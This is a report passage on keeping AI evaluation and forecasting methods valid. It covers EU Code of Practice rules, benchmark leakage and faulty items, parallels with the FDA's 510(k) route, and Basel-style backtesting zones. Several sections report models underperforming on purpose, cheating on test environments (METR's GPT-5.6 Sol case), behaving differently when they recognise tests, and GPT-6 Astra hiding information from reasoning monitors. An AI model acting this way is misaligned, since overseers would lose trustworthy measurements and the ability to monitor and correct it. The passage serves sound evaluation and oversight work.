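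Low scores may also reflect a lack of effort by the testers. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for instance through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. Suppose good elicitation adds 10 points to either model's score. The flagship scores 60% after months of elicitation, and the small model scores 58% after one afternoon with a standard prompt. With equal effort, the small model would score 68%, 8 points above the flagship. Developers usually want high benchmark scores, but in this test they benefit from low ones. A simple check is to compare the safety team's figures with those in the company's advertising.

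The flagship's score can be misleading too. If benchmark questions leaked into its training data, its 60% is inflated, and a new model that scores 58% without having seen the questions may be more capable. The developer should therefore test both models again, with the same elicitation and some new questions, instead of relying on the flagship's old score.

A model that can tell it is being evaluated might also underperform deliberately, which the Code classes as deception. The Code requires techniques, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), that minimise both weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance. Testers also have to elicit abilities as well as relevant attackers could, and test the model with the tools that real users will have. These requirements apply to the benchmarks in the similarity test, but not to the quick checks that developers run during training.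 Their effectiveness still depends on how well the techniques work, and a model that hid an ability from all of them would pass.

The safety margin can absorb some of these errors. Suppose the developer tolerates a 2-point excess but thinks the small model's elicitation could have fallen short by 3 points. The upper bound on the measured difference then has to be −1 point or lower. With 1,000 paired items and disagreement on 18% of them, the sampling error is about 2.2 points, so the small model has to score at least 3.2 points below the flagship. This method won't work for propensities, because a margin in benchmark points can't make up for a greater tendency to deceive.

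Developers could also test the similarity argument against outcomes. They could take pairs of fully assessed models, apply the benchmark comparison as if only one had been assessed, and count how often a model that passed turned out to be riskier than the other. If this never happened in 30 independent pairs, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 10%. The Code already states that a developer's general safety margin should take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Few developers have 30 suitable pairs, so they would need to pool their records.

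### The 510(k) route for medical devices

American regulators have accepted a similar argument for medical devices since 1976. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must also show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

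A predicate may have reached the market through 510(k), so one device can rely on a second, which relied on a third. The oldest predicates were on sale before the law took effect in 1976, and many had never been systematically assessed for safety and effectiveness. Models from before July 2025 are in a comparable position under the Code.

Metal-on-metal hip implants became the system's best-known failure. In these implants a metal ball moves in a metal cup, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. The FDA cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. A British registry had found that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. The acceptable rate under British guidance was 10% within ten years.

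*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL's predicates back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ancestors included early metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had largely abandoned. Each new device could differ from its predecessor in ways that looked minor, and nobody had to test the accumulated changes in patients before the new device went on sale.

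The FDA asked the independent Institute of Medicine to review the 510(k) process. The institute's committee concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that the process generally does not evaluate whether devices are safe and effective. The process shows only that they resemble earlier devices, whose own safety may never have been established. The committee held that no adjustment could turn such a comparison into a real safety assessment and recommended replacing the process. It did not claim that the devices on the market were generally dangerous.

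The FDA disagreed with the main recommendation. Jeffrey Shuren, who headed its device centre, replied that the agency should keep 510(k) and continue to improve it. The FDA had a reasonable case. Most devices change gradually, and a full trial for every new syringe or thermometer would be expensive and reveal little. The FDA can also ask for clinical data when a comparison leaves questions unanswered.

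The FDA's later reforms nevertheless addressed several of the committee's complaints. In 2014 it issued guidance that stopped manufacturers from combining the intended use of one predicate with the technology of another. In 2016 it made manufacturers of metal-on-metal total hip replacements apply for full premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 it reported that nearly 20% of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and in 2019 it set out a way for some well-understood devices to meet fixed performance standards instead of matching a predicate. In draft guidance from 2023, it advised manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls.

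The European Code is stricter than 510(k) about failed references. It gives developers six months to replace one or complete the full assessment, whereas devices don't automatically lose their 510(k) clearance when the predicate they relied on turns out to be unsafe. But the FDA reviews a manufacturer's comparison before the device goes on sale, while under the Code developers judge their own comparisons.

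### Whether the Code allows chains of reference models

If the small model passes, the developer may later want to use it as the reference for another model. If each generation is allowed to score up to 2 points higher than the last, the fifth successor could solve 70% of the items, compared with 60% for the original flagship. Each increase would look negligible, but nobody would have assessed a model that capable.

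The Code's text doesn't settle whether a developer may do this. Unless it was released before the Code, a reference model must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A developer could argue that the small model has done so even though it used the exemption from external evaluation, because all models must go through this process before release and the exemption is part of its rules. The argument also has some support from the Code's principle that developers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

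The wording on failed references, however, suggests that a model exempted from parts of the full process cannot itself be a reference. When a model's reference loses its status and no replacement is available, the developer has to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. If those parts were still missing, the small model had not completed the full process and could not have been a reference. The Code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A chain of references that relies on one assessment for many generations of models serves that purpose badly. The stricter interpretation therefore seems better, but only guidance from the AI Office or a revision of the text could settle the question.

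Chains would also weaken the six-month rule. If the flagship lost its status, the developer would have six months to find a new reference for the small model. It could argue that the small model remained a valid reference until that search failed, and that the next model in the chain then had another six months.

A developer can compare every new model directly with the last one that had a full assessment, including external evaluation, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed. This takes almost no extra work, provided that the developer can still run the old model on new test items.

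## Why a validated method stops predicting

An evaluation method can lose its predictive validity even if nobody edits it, because models, graders and users change. The size of the forecast error doesn't reveal the cause. If false claims are suddenly four times as common as the chat developer forecast, the new model may make fewer false claims when it detects a test, or users may be giving it longer tasks. Distinguishing these causes requires a separate check for each.

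### The model recognises the test

Most conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 complete six groups of these tests, including contest mathematics, bug fixing and tests for scheming. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. This detector labelled 98.9–100% of the runs in every group as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those from deployment simulation. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

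If a model can tell a test from real use when asked directly, this shows only that the difference is detectable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking doesn't reveal whether the model noticed while doing the task. Even if it did notice, its behaviour may not have changed, since a model that recognises a contest problem may solve it just as it would for a student.

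Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning and found mentions of being in an alignment test in 26.8% of the scheming runs and 0.018% of real conversations. Nearly all of the scheming runs with such mentions came from a single dataset, "Sabotage safety eval", whose subject may itself have prompted them. The researchers found no such mentions in the mathematics and coding tests, although the detector had recognised almost every run. This absence is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the tests, because *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a model can distinguish tests from real use internally and rarely mention it.

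Another language model rated how much the stated awareness had influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real use. This suggests that the awareness affected GPT-5.2's behaviour, but the rating depends on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the decision.

Stronger evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from experiments that change the recognition directly. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that separates test prompts from real ones, then push the model along it, which is called steering. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports steering the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 harmful requests. Steering changed the share of requests that succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, while pushes in random directions had no such effect.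 The model was safer when steered towards "deployment" and riskier when steered towards "evaluation", the opposite of what people usually fear. Earlier experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem also found that the size and direction of the effect vary between models, so a developer can't correct for recognition by adding a fixed amount to every score.

A model's ability to recognize a test can also change from one version to the next. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models became better at detecting signs of a test after they were trained to be more sycophantic. A method could therefore predict well for three models and fail for a fourth whose training put more weight on pleasing people.

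When a model recognises tests, the gap between its test and real behaviour is large on artificial tests and small on replayed conversations. To check whether recognition causes the gap, a developer can vary the cues and keep the work the same. Suppose the files in the chat pipeline's mock tools all have the same creation date and names like "sample_1". The developer gives them realistic dates and names in a random half of 20,000 runs. If the model makes 10 false claims in the unchanged half and 40 in the realistic half, the cues probably affected its honesty. If it makes about 10 in both, even though the detector labels far fewer of the realistic runs as tests, recognition is probably not the problem.

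### Scores reach the ceiling

A test no longer distinguishes between models once they all solve nearly every problem. FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reached this point at its hardest level, Tier 4, in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated (量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026). Earlier that year, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 38% on an older version of the tier (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

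OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 as 98%. Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the score would match 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems. The 95% interval for that result is about 87% to 99.9%. A better model could solve at most one more of these problems, and a model with a true success rate of 93% would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

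A harder test may not help immediately. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. By the rule of three, a system that solves none of 68 problems could still have a true success rate of about 4.4%, so we can't yet conclude from this test that Astra is better than the others. The low scores do show that reaching the top score on one test doesn't mean a system has reached the limit of mathematical ability.

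Safety tests have the same problem when models almost never fail. GPT-5.4, for example, failed none of OpenAI's difficult prompts about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing but still produced both kinds of content in real use. In either case, scores bunch together while outcomes still differ. The quickest check is to count the items that one model passes and another fails. If few remain, the test can barely distinguish the models, whatever other flaws it has.

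### Leaked items, faulty items and training towards the test

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems that METR's maintainers also examined, had nearly stopped rising by early 2026. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The slowdown had causes other than the approaching ceiling it suggested.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the automated tests. Some tests required details that were not in the problem description. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that a programmer had no reason to choose. Other tests checked for extra features that the description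 had left out.

That percentage is about 82 of the 500 problems. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, so the leading score of 80.9% was already close to the highest that a model could be expected to reach honestly.

Models can pass a faulty item if they already know the answer, and the audit found signs of this too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mention a detail that the tests required but the problem didn't state. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for certain problems. GPT-5 had the answers and might have given some away, so another model checked the strongest cases for such hints. The results show that problems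 had leaked into training data, but not how much this raised any model's score.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with human supervision identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Both reviews examined only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so they could have missed faults in the rest.

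Unlike the earlier audit, this one counted tasks as broken if their tests were lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found a lower figure of 15–24%, partly because that figure covers only unsolvable tasks, and a task with lenient tests can still be solved.

The audit also makes the 80.3% score look odd. That score means the model solved about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Engineers chose lenient tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, about 36 of its passes were on tasks with other faults. Lucky guesses or leaked answers could explain these passes, though OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro than in its predecessor, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

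Faulty items also occur outside software benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

To detect leaks, evaluators can compare scores on exposed items with scores on items of similar difficulty that the developer has never seen. FrontierMath allows a partial version of this check, because Epoch AI withholds some material from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. It had all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 but the solutions to only 237, so the comparison on those tiers can detect only leaked solutions. The model solved 52% of the Tier 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4 it did worse on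 the problems OpenAI had, solving 25% of them and 55% of those Epoch had withheld. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the check gives no good evidence of a leak but used too few problems to rule out a large one.

Fresh items also help distinguish leaked answers from test recognition. New problems in the same format look as much like a test as the old ones, so a lower score on them suggests that the old answers leaked.

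Training *towards* a test is harder to detect. A developer might train a model on thousands of bug-fixing exercises in the benchmark's style without including any benchmark items. The model would then also do well on fresh items in that style. To see whether the improvement carries over, the developer has to test the same skill in another form or look at the model's performance on real work. Old results are the most useful evidence for finding faulty items. Problems that strong models keep failing deserve expert review first, as do problems that they pass despite having no fair way to reach the answer.

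### The scoring rule stops giving one answer

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. METR's usual rule treats such an attempt as a failure, but other treatments gave very different time horizons:

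| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Under the usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would have put it far ahead of both.

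METR's rule had not changed, but it mattered more because cheating had become common. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest successes, 35 honest failures and 25 cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 40 / 75 ≈ 53% if the evaluator discards it. The model falls below METR's 50% line only under the first rule. With two cheating attempts in 100, the three rates would differ by at most two percentage points.

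All three rules for scoring cheating make a doubtful assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as the skill the task was meant to measure. Discarding the attempts assumes that removing them is neutral, but doing so left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks.

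METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That is reasonable for a rough judgement about risk, but a decision that depended on the time horizon itself would have lost its main evidence. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the problem may be larger or smaller in another setup.

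Ambiguous scoring is easy to diagnose because the evaluator can rescore the stored transcripts under each defensible rule, without new runs. If the results are similar, the choice of rule doesn't explain the failed predictions. The same check would help the chat developer if its models began to write "the tests should pass now", which some graders would label a false claim and others a prediction.

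### The grader loses its evidence or changes version

Some graders can recognise a behaviour only from the reasoning a model writes before it answers. For example, OpenAI's category of fabricated facts covers claims that a model presents as true although its reasoning indicates they are not. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, the grader will find fewer cases even if the model fabricates facts as often as the previous one.

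GPT-6 Astra may be such a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. In some adversarial tests, Astra underperformed on purpose and the monitors didn't detect it. The model's system card describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra conceals things in ordinary use. OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

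Still, a lower rate of flags is now harder to interpret. Suppose two models each make 30 deceptive replies in 10,000, and their written reasoning reveals 27 of the older model's but only 12 of the newer model's. The measured rate falls from 0.27% to 0.12%, so the newer model seems more than twice as honest even though both deceive equally often. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the grader relied on written reasoning, part of that drop could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less.

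Comparing the forecast with production won't expose this fault, because the same grader labels both. The developer needs labels based on evidence that the model's wording can't influence. The chat developer is fairly well placed, since its grader compares replies with tool logs. A developer without such logs could have experts check a sample of factual claims against outside sources.

A developer can detect a change in the grader's version by regrading old transcripts. When OpenAI's graders changed after the release of GPT-5, Williams and colleagues recalculated that model's results on the difficult prompts before comparing them with those of later models. Otherwise a change of grader could have looked like a change in behaviour. Regrading doesn't detect lost evidence, because the old transcripts still contain the older models' reasoning.

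### People use the model for different work

Even a perfect test becomes outdated when users change what they ask for. Williams and colleagues mention possible reasons for such changes, including new applications, new connections to outside tools and seasonal habits. Privacy rules can have a similar effect by changing the sample of conversations the developer may read, even if use stays the same.

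For the chat developer, the shift that matters most is towards tools and long tasks. Suppose the model makes false claims in 0.05% of replies after short jobs and 0.6% after jobs with more than ten tool calls. When the developer built its test, long jobs were 5% of use, so the expected rate was

0.95 × 0.05% + 0.05 × 0.6% ≈ 0.08%

Six months later they are 30% of use:

0.70 × 0.05% + 0.30 × 0.6% ≈ 0.22%

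The rate is now above the developer's limit of 0.2%, although the model behaves exactly as it did before within each kind of job.

To check whether changed use explains the error, the developer weights the rates from the original test by the current mix of work and compares the result with what auditors observe. If the reweighted forecast is right, changed use explains the error. If the rates have risen within each group, either something else is wrong or the groups are too broad to show a move to harder work. The developer has no old rates to reweight for kinds of work that the test never included, and forecasts from chat conversations have already proved weak for agent work.

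### From symptom to cause

Several causes can operate at once, as they did in SWE-bench Verified, where faulty tests lowered scores and leaked answers raised them. A developer should therefore measure how much of the error each cause explains and keep looking if much remains. The developer can start with stored transcripts, because rescoring and regrading them takes no new runs. Reweighting by current use is also quick, but fresh test items and experiments with cues take longer. Running the current model on its own traffic will separately show whether the simulated environment is inaccurate.

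| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial tests mispredict real behaviour, but replayed conversations predict it well | The model recognises the test and behaves differently | Vary the test cues at random and keep the tasks the same |
| Models score almost alike, near 100% or near zero, but differ in use | Ceiling or floor | Count the items on which the models disagree |
| Scores are higher on exposed items than on fresh ones of equal difficulty | Leaked items | Probe the model for recall of the exposed items |
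| Scores rise on old and fresh items alike, but real work doesn't improve | Training towards the test | Test the same skill in a different format |
| Strong models keep failing the same items, or pass items that have no fair solution | Faulty items | Have experts review those items, then rescore without the broken ones |
| One set of transcripts gives very different results under defensible rules | Ambiguous scoring | Find the type of case that causes the difference and count it separately |
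| Old transcripts get new labels | Changed grader | Compare both versions with human labels |
| Forecast and production agree, but auditors with other evidence find more cases | Grader has lost its evidence | Measure the share of known cases that the grader misses, model by model |
| The overall rate changes, but rates within each kind of task stay steady | Changed use | Reweight the old rates by the current mix of tasks |

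## Scheduling and running re-validation

Developers need to compare forecasts with outcomes regularly so they can notice when a forecast fails and then look for the cause. Re-validation repeats this comparison on a schedule and whenever something important changes. Each round should end with a decision to keep using the method, accept a larger error from it, or stop relying on it.

### One cycle from start to finish

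Suppose the chat developer plans to release a new model on 1 March. One cycle could run like this:

1. In February the developer freezes the method. It archives the requests, system prompt, mock tools, grader version, scoring formula and decision rule, so that somebody could run the same pipeline a year later.
2. It records a forecast that 0.08% of replies will contain a false claim, with a 90% interval of 0.04% to 0.16%. If its intervals are well calibrated, nine out of ten will contain the rate that auditors later observe.
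3. It fixes the outcome window, 1 March to 29 May, and writes down how many replies the auditors will read and which conversations they can't see.
4. Auditors with access to the tool logs label 40,000 random replies from those 90 days. They find 60 false claims, or 0.15%.
5. The developer scores the forecast. The observed rate is inside the interval, and the multiplicative error is 1.9×. It also checks whether the previous model's rate would have been a better forecast.
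6. It applies a rule that it wrote in February to decide whether the method is still good enough.
7. It lists the earlier decisions that relied on the method and checks whether they still stand.

In OpenAI's deployment simulation study, Williams and colleagues followed much of this procedure, but they registered a single rate for each category, without an interval to show how large an error to expect. As a result, nobody can say whether their underestimate of harassment counts as a miss.

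The interval has to allow for random variation in the audit as well as the method's usual error. Otherwise, when the audit finds only a few false claims, a good forecast will often look wrong.

The list in the last step can be short, because it only has to cover decisions that still rest on a forecast alone. Once auditors have measured a model's real rate, the old forecast for that model matters little. Suppose the developer has just released two other models without the automatic check, on forecasts of 0.05% and 0.09%. It assumed that real rates could be up to twice the forecast, so it set the release limit at 0.1%, half the acceptable rate of 0.2%, and both models met it. If the latest cycle shows that real rates can be three times the forecast, the two models' rates could be as high as 0.15% and 0.27%. The second exceeds 0.2%, so the developer should reopen that decision, for example by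 switching the check on until auditors have a result.

### What to keep fixed between cycles

The developer will want to replace old test requests as people start using the model for other things. But if the developer replaces all the requests and changes the grader and the model at the same time, it can't tell which of these changed the score.

The developer could keep 10,000 of its 40,000 requests and draw the other 30,000 from recent traffic. Suppose the overall false-claim rate rises from 0.08% to 0.14%. If the rate is still 0.08% on the fixed requests but 0.16% on the new ones, the new requests are harder. If it is 0.14% on both, the model or the grader has changed, and regrading the previous model's stored replies will show which. The developer should run each fixed request several times, because a single run would produce only about eight false claims, too few to compare.

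A fixed sample of human-labeled replies can be used to check the grader in the same way. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain about one false claim, so the developer should choose a set with more of them, perhaps 200 replies with false claims and 800 without. If the grader catches 180 of the 200 in one cycle and 160 in the next, it has become worse at finding false claims, regardless of how the new model behaves.

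Auditors' standards can also become stricter or looser over time. To check for this, new auditors can relabel some of the old replies without seeing the original labels.

Fixed material goes out of date, and it becomes useless if a model trains on it. The developer therefore also needs fresh requests and fresh human labels in every cycle, and should keep the fixed set away from the teams that train models.

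### Who should hold the outcome data

Anyone who sees outcomes early can adjust a forecast, extend the window or find a reason to exclude some conversations, perhaps without meaning to. The forecasting team should therefore not have access to outcomes until it has submitted its forecasts. Giving all the data to an outsider would prevent early access, but it would also expose private conversations.

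A workable compromise is for a separate team inside the company to keep the conversations, run the audit and release only the counts. The team would send the counts to the forecasters and, at the same time, to an outside body like the one proposed earlier for OpenAI's forecasts.

The EU Code of Practice partly supports the internal division. It presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility for risk properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk isn't also in charge of research or products. That executive would be a natural choice to keep the outcome data. In the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, developers also commit to keeping detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. Developers should keep the forecasts and outcome counts for as long, because a count is of little use without the forecast it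 tests.

### Dates and triggers in the Code of Practice

The Code already gives developers of the most advanced models a timetable that re-validation could follow:

| When | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reason to doubt its safety framework or its own adherence to it | Assesses the framework |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Gives the AI Office an updated Model Report |
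| When it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined" | Updates the Model Report within a reasonable time |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that triggers such an update | Completes the update and the full risk assessment behind it |

The yearly assessment covers whether the framework suits the developer's models, now and over the next 12 months, and whether the developer has followed it. If the assessment shows a risk of future lapses, the developer has to plan how to prevent them.

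The developer can skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) haven't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model passes the similarity test for every risk the developer has identified.

Under the first exception, a problem could go unnoticed, because a model can stay the same while its users move from short jobs to long ones, as in the earlier example where the rate of false claims rose from 0.08% to 0.22%. The Code's separate trigger for updates is meant to cover such cases. Its examples include material changes in use, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted".

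A failed forecast could be that kind of development. But the timetable doesn't specifically require anyone to compare a forecast with an outcome, so a developer could meet every date without learning that a forecast had failed. The Code's examples of monitoring after release, such as collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding faults and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, don't include such a comparison either.

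A developer can close this gap itself. Every Model Report must state the foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. The developer could say there that the case no longer holds if, for instance, five or more of its 20 forecasts turn out wrong. Meeting that condition would be one of the Code's examples of grounds for an update.

### From past errors to a safety margin

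The Code's rule on safety margins gives past accuracy as an example of the uncertainties that a margin must account for. The Code prescribes no formula, but the Model Report must give details of the margin.

One simple approach is to multiply the forecast by the largest error that past forecasts usually stayed within. For OpenAI's forecasts from old public chats, 95% were within a factor of 11. A developer using that method would treat a forecast of 3 per 100,000 as a rate of up to

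3 × 11 = 33 per 100,000

and ask whether it could accept 33. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, about 2.5% of real rates would be higher still.

A factor from one method shouldn't be applied to another, so a developer that forecasts from recent private traffic needs its own record of forecasts and real rates. Building that record takes more data than one might expect. In the figures that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, 19 of the 20 real rates were no more than about 3.5 times the forecast, but the rate for calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast. A factor meant to cover 95% of cases could therefore be 3.5 or 21, depending on how one treats that single category.

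A margin as large as the worst of the 20 earlier errors is safer. If the next error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with those 20, it has a 1 in 21 chance, just under 5%, of being the largest. A smaller margin would not keep the risk of exceeding it below 5%. With the larger margin, a forecast of 3 per 100,000 becomes 63.

OpenAI might reasonably object that it has since fixed the sampling software it suspects caused the calculator-hacking error. Leaving that case out would cut the margin by five-sixths, so someone other than the forecasting team should decide whether the fix justifies excluding it. A good test would be whether the repaired pipeline gives the right rate for a model whose real rate is known.

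### How banks backtest their risk models

Bank regulators have a fixed rule for deciding when a forecasting method has failed too often. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published it in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), and its current standards include a revised version.

Banks hold capital to absorb trading losses, and some use their own risk models to calculate how much they need. Each day, the model estimates the value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have 2 or 3 exceptions.

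The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones. The middle zone is called amber in the current text and yellow in some other rulebooks. The last two columns below follow from probabilities in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model with three times too many exceptions |
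|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 13% |
| Amber (yellow) | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22% |

The supervisor uses the multiplier to calculate how much capital the bank must hold. A bank in the red zone has a multiplier a third higher than a bank in the green zone, and the supervisor may also forbid it to use the model. The increases in the amber zone are roughly large enough to restore the model's coverage to 99% of days. For example, five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days. If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, multiplying the model's figure by about 1.13 restores 99% coverage, so the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.70.

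The Committee chose zones because no single cut-off works well. Rejecting models with five or more exceptions would exclude 11% of accurate ones, while raising the cut-off to ten would accept 78% of models that produce exceptions three times as often as they should.

The rule counts a day as an exception if the bank can't produce the loss or the model's figure, so the bank gains nothing by losing data. This detail would be useful for AI. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with real use because it had changed the pipeline too much. Under a similar rule, all of those forecasts would count as misses.

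The bank also has to count exceptions twice, once using its actual losses and once using the losses it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged. The higher count decides the zone. The second calculation removes the effect of trading during the day, which the model isn't designed to predict. An AI developer can similarly score its forecast against both the observed rate and that rate reweighted to the old mix of tasks. If the forecast fails only against the observed rate, the likely reason is that use has changed.

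Banks must document and explain every exception. They may disregard one only if they already hold enough separate capital against the cause of the loss, and the supervisor has been told and doesn't object.

Banks also have more reliable outcome data than AI developers, because they must calculate actual losses with the same pricing models, market data and systems that they use for their reported daily results. To make an outcome look better for the backtest, a bank would have to falsify its ordinary accounts too. An AI developer's outcome labels usually exist only for validation or safety monitoring, so an outside check on them is more important.

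### Twenty forecasts in place of 250 days

An AI developer doesn't get 250 outcomes a year. Suppose the chat developer now forecasts 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each release, each with a 90% interval. A well-calibrated method should miss about two of them. If the forecasts are independent, the chance of k misses when the true miss rate is q is

P(k) = [20! / (k! (20 − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(20 − k)

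Adding up these probabilities gives a version of the Basel zones:

| Zone | Misses out of 20 | Chance if 10% of intervals miss, as intended | Chance if 30% miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 96% | 24% |
| Amber | 5–7 | 4% | 53% |
| Red | 8 or more | 0.04% | 23% |

A good method would have five or more misses only about 4% of the time, while a method that misses three times as often as it should would have five or more about 76% of the time. The Committee's formula for other sample sizes would start the amber zone at four misses. That would catch more bad methods, but it would also flag a good one 13% of the time.

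In the green zone, the developer can continue as before. In the amber zone, it can widen its intervals, as a supervisor raises a bank's multiplier. Suppose its intervals run from half the forecast to double it, and 6 of 20 outcomes fall outside them. If errors follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, intervals that contain 70% of outcomes must be 1.59 times as wide on that scale to contain 90%. The new intervals would run from about a third of the forecast to triple it (2^1.59 ≈ 3). For the false-claims forecast, this lowers the release limit from 0.1% to about 0.07%.

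In the red zone, the developer should stop using the method for release decisions. Bank trading desks with more than 12 exceptions in a year have to switch to a standard formula set by regulators. Similarly, the chat developer would release every model with the automatic check until the method passes re-validation.

A green result is only moderately reassuring, since about a quarter of methods with a 30% miss rate would get one. The test is worse at detecting smaller faults. If 20% of intervals miss, twice the intended share, the developer would see five or more misses only 37% of the time. Pooling three releases, for 60 forecasts, and flagging the method at 11 or more misses raises the chance of detecting that fault to 68%, with a 3% chance of a false alarm.

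Some misses matter more than others, and a total count doesn't show which. The developer should count false alarms and missed warnings separately, and investigate any miss on a severe behaviour at once, even when the total is within the acceptable range.

### Misses that share a cause

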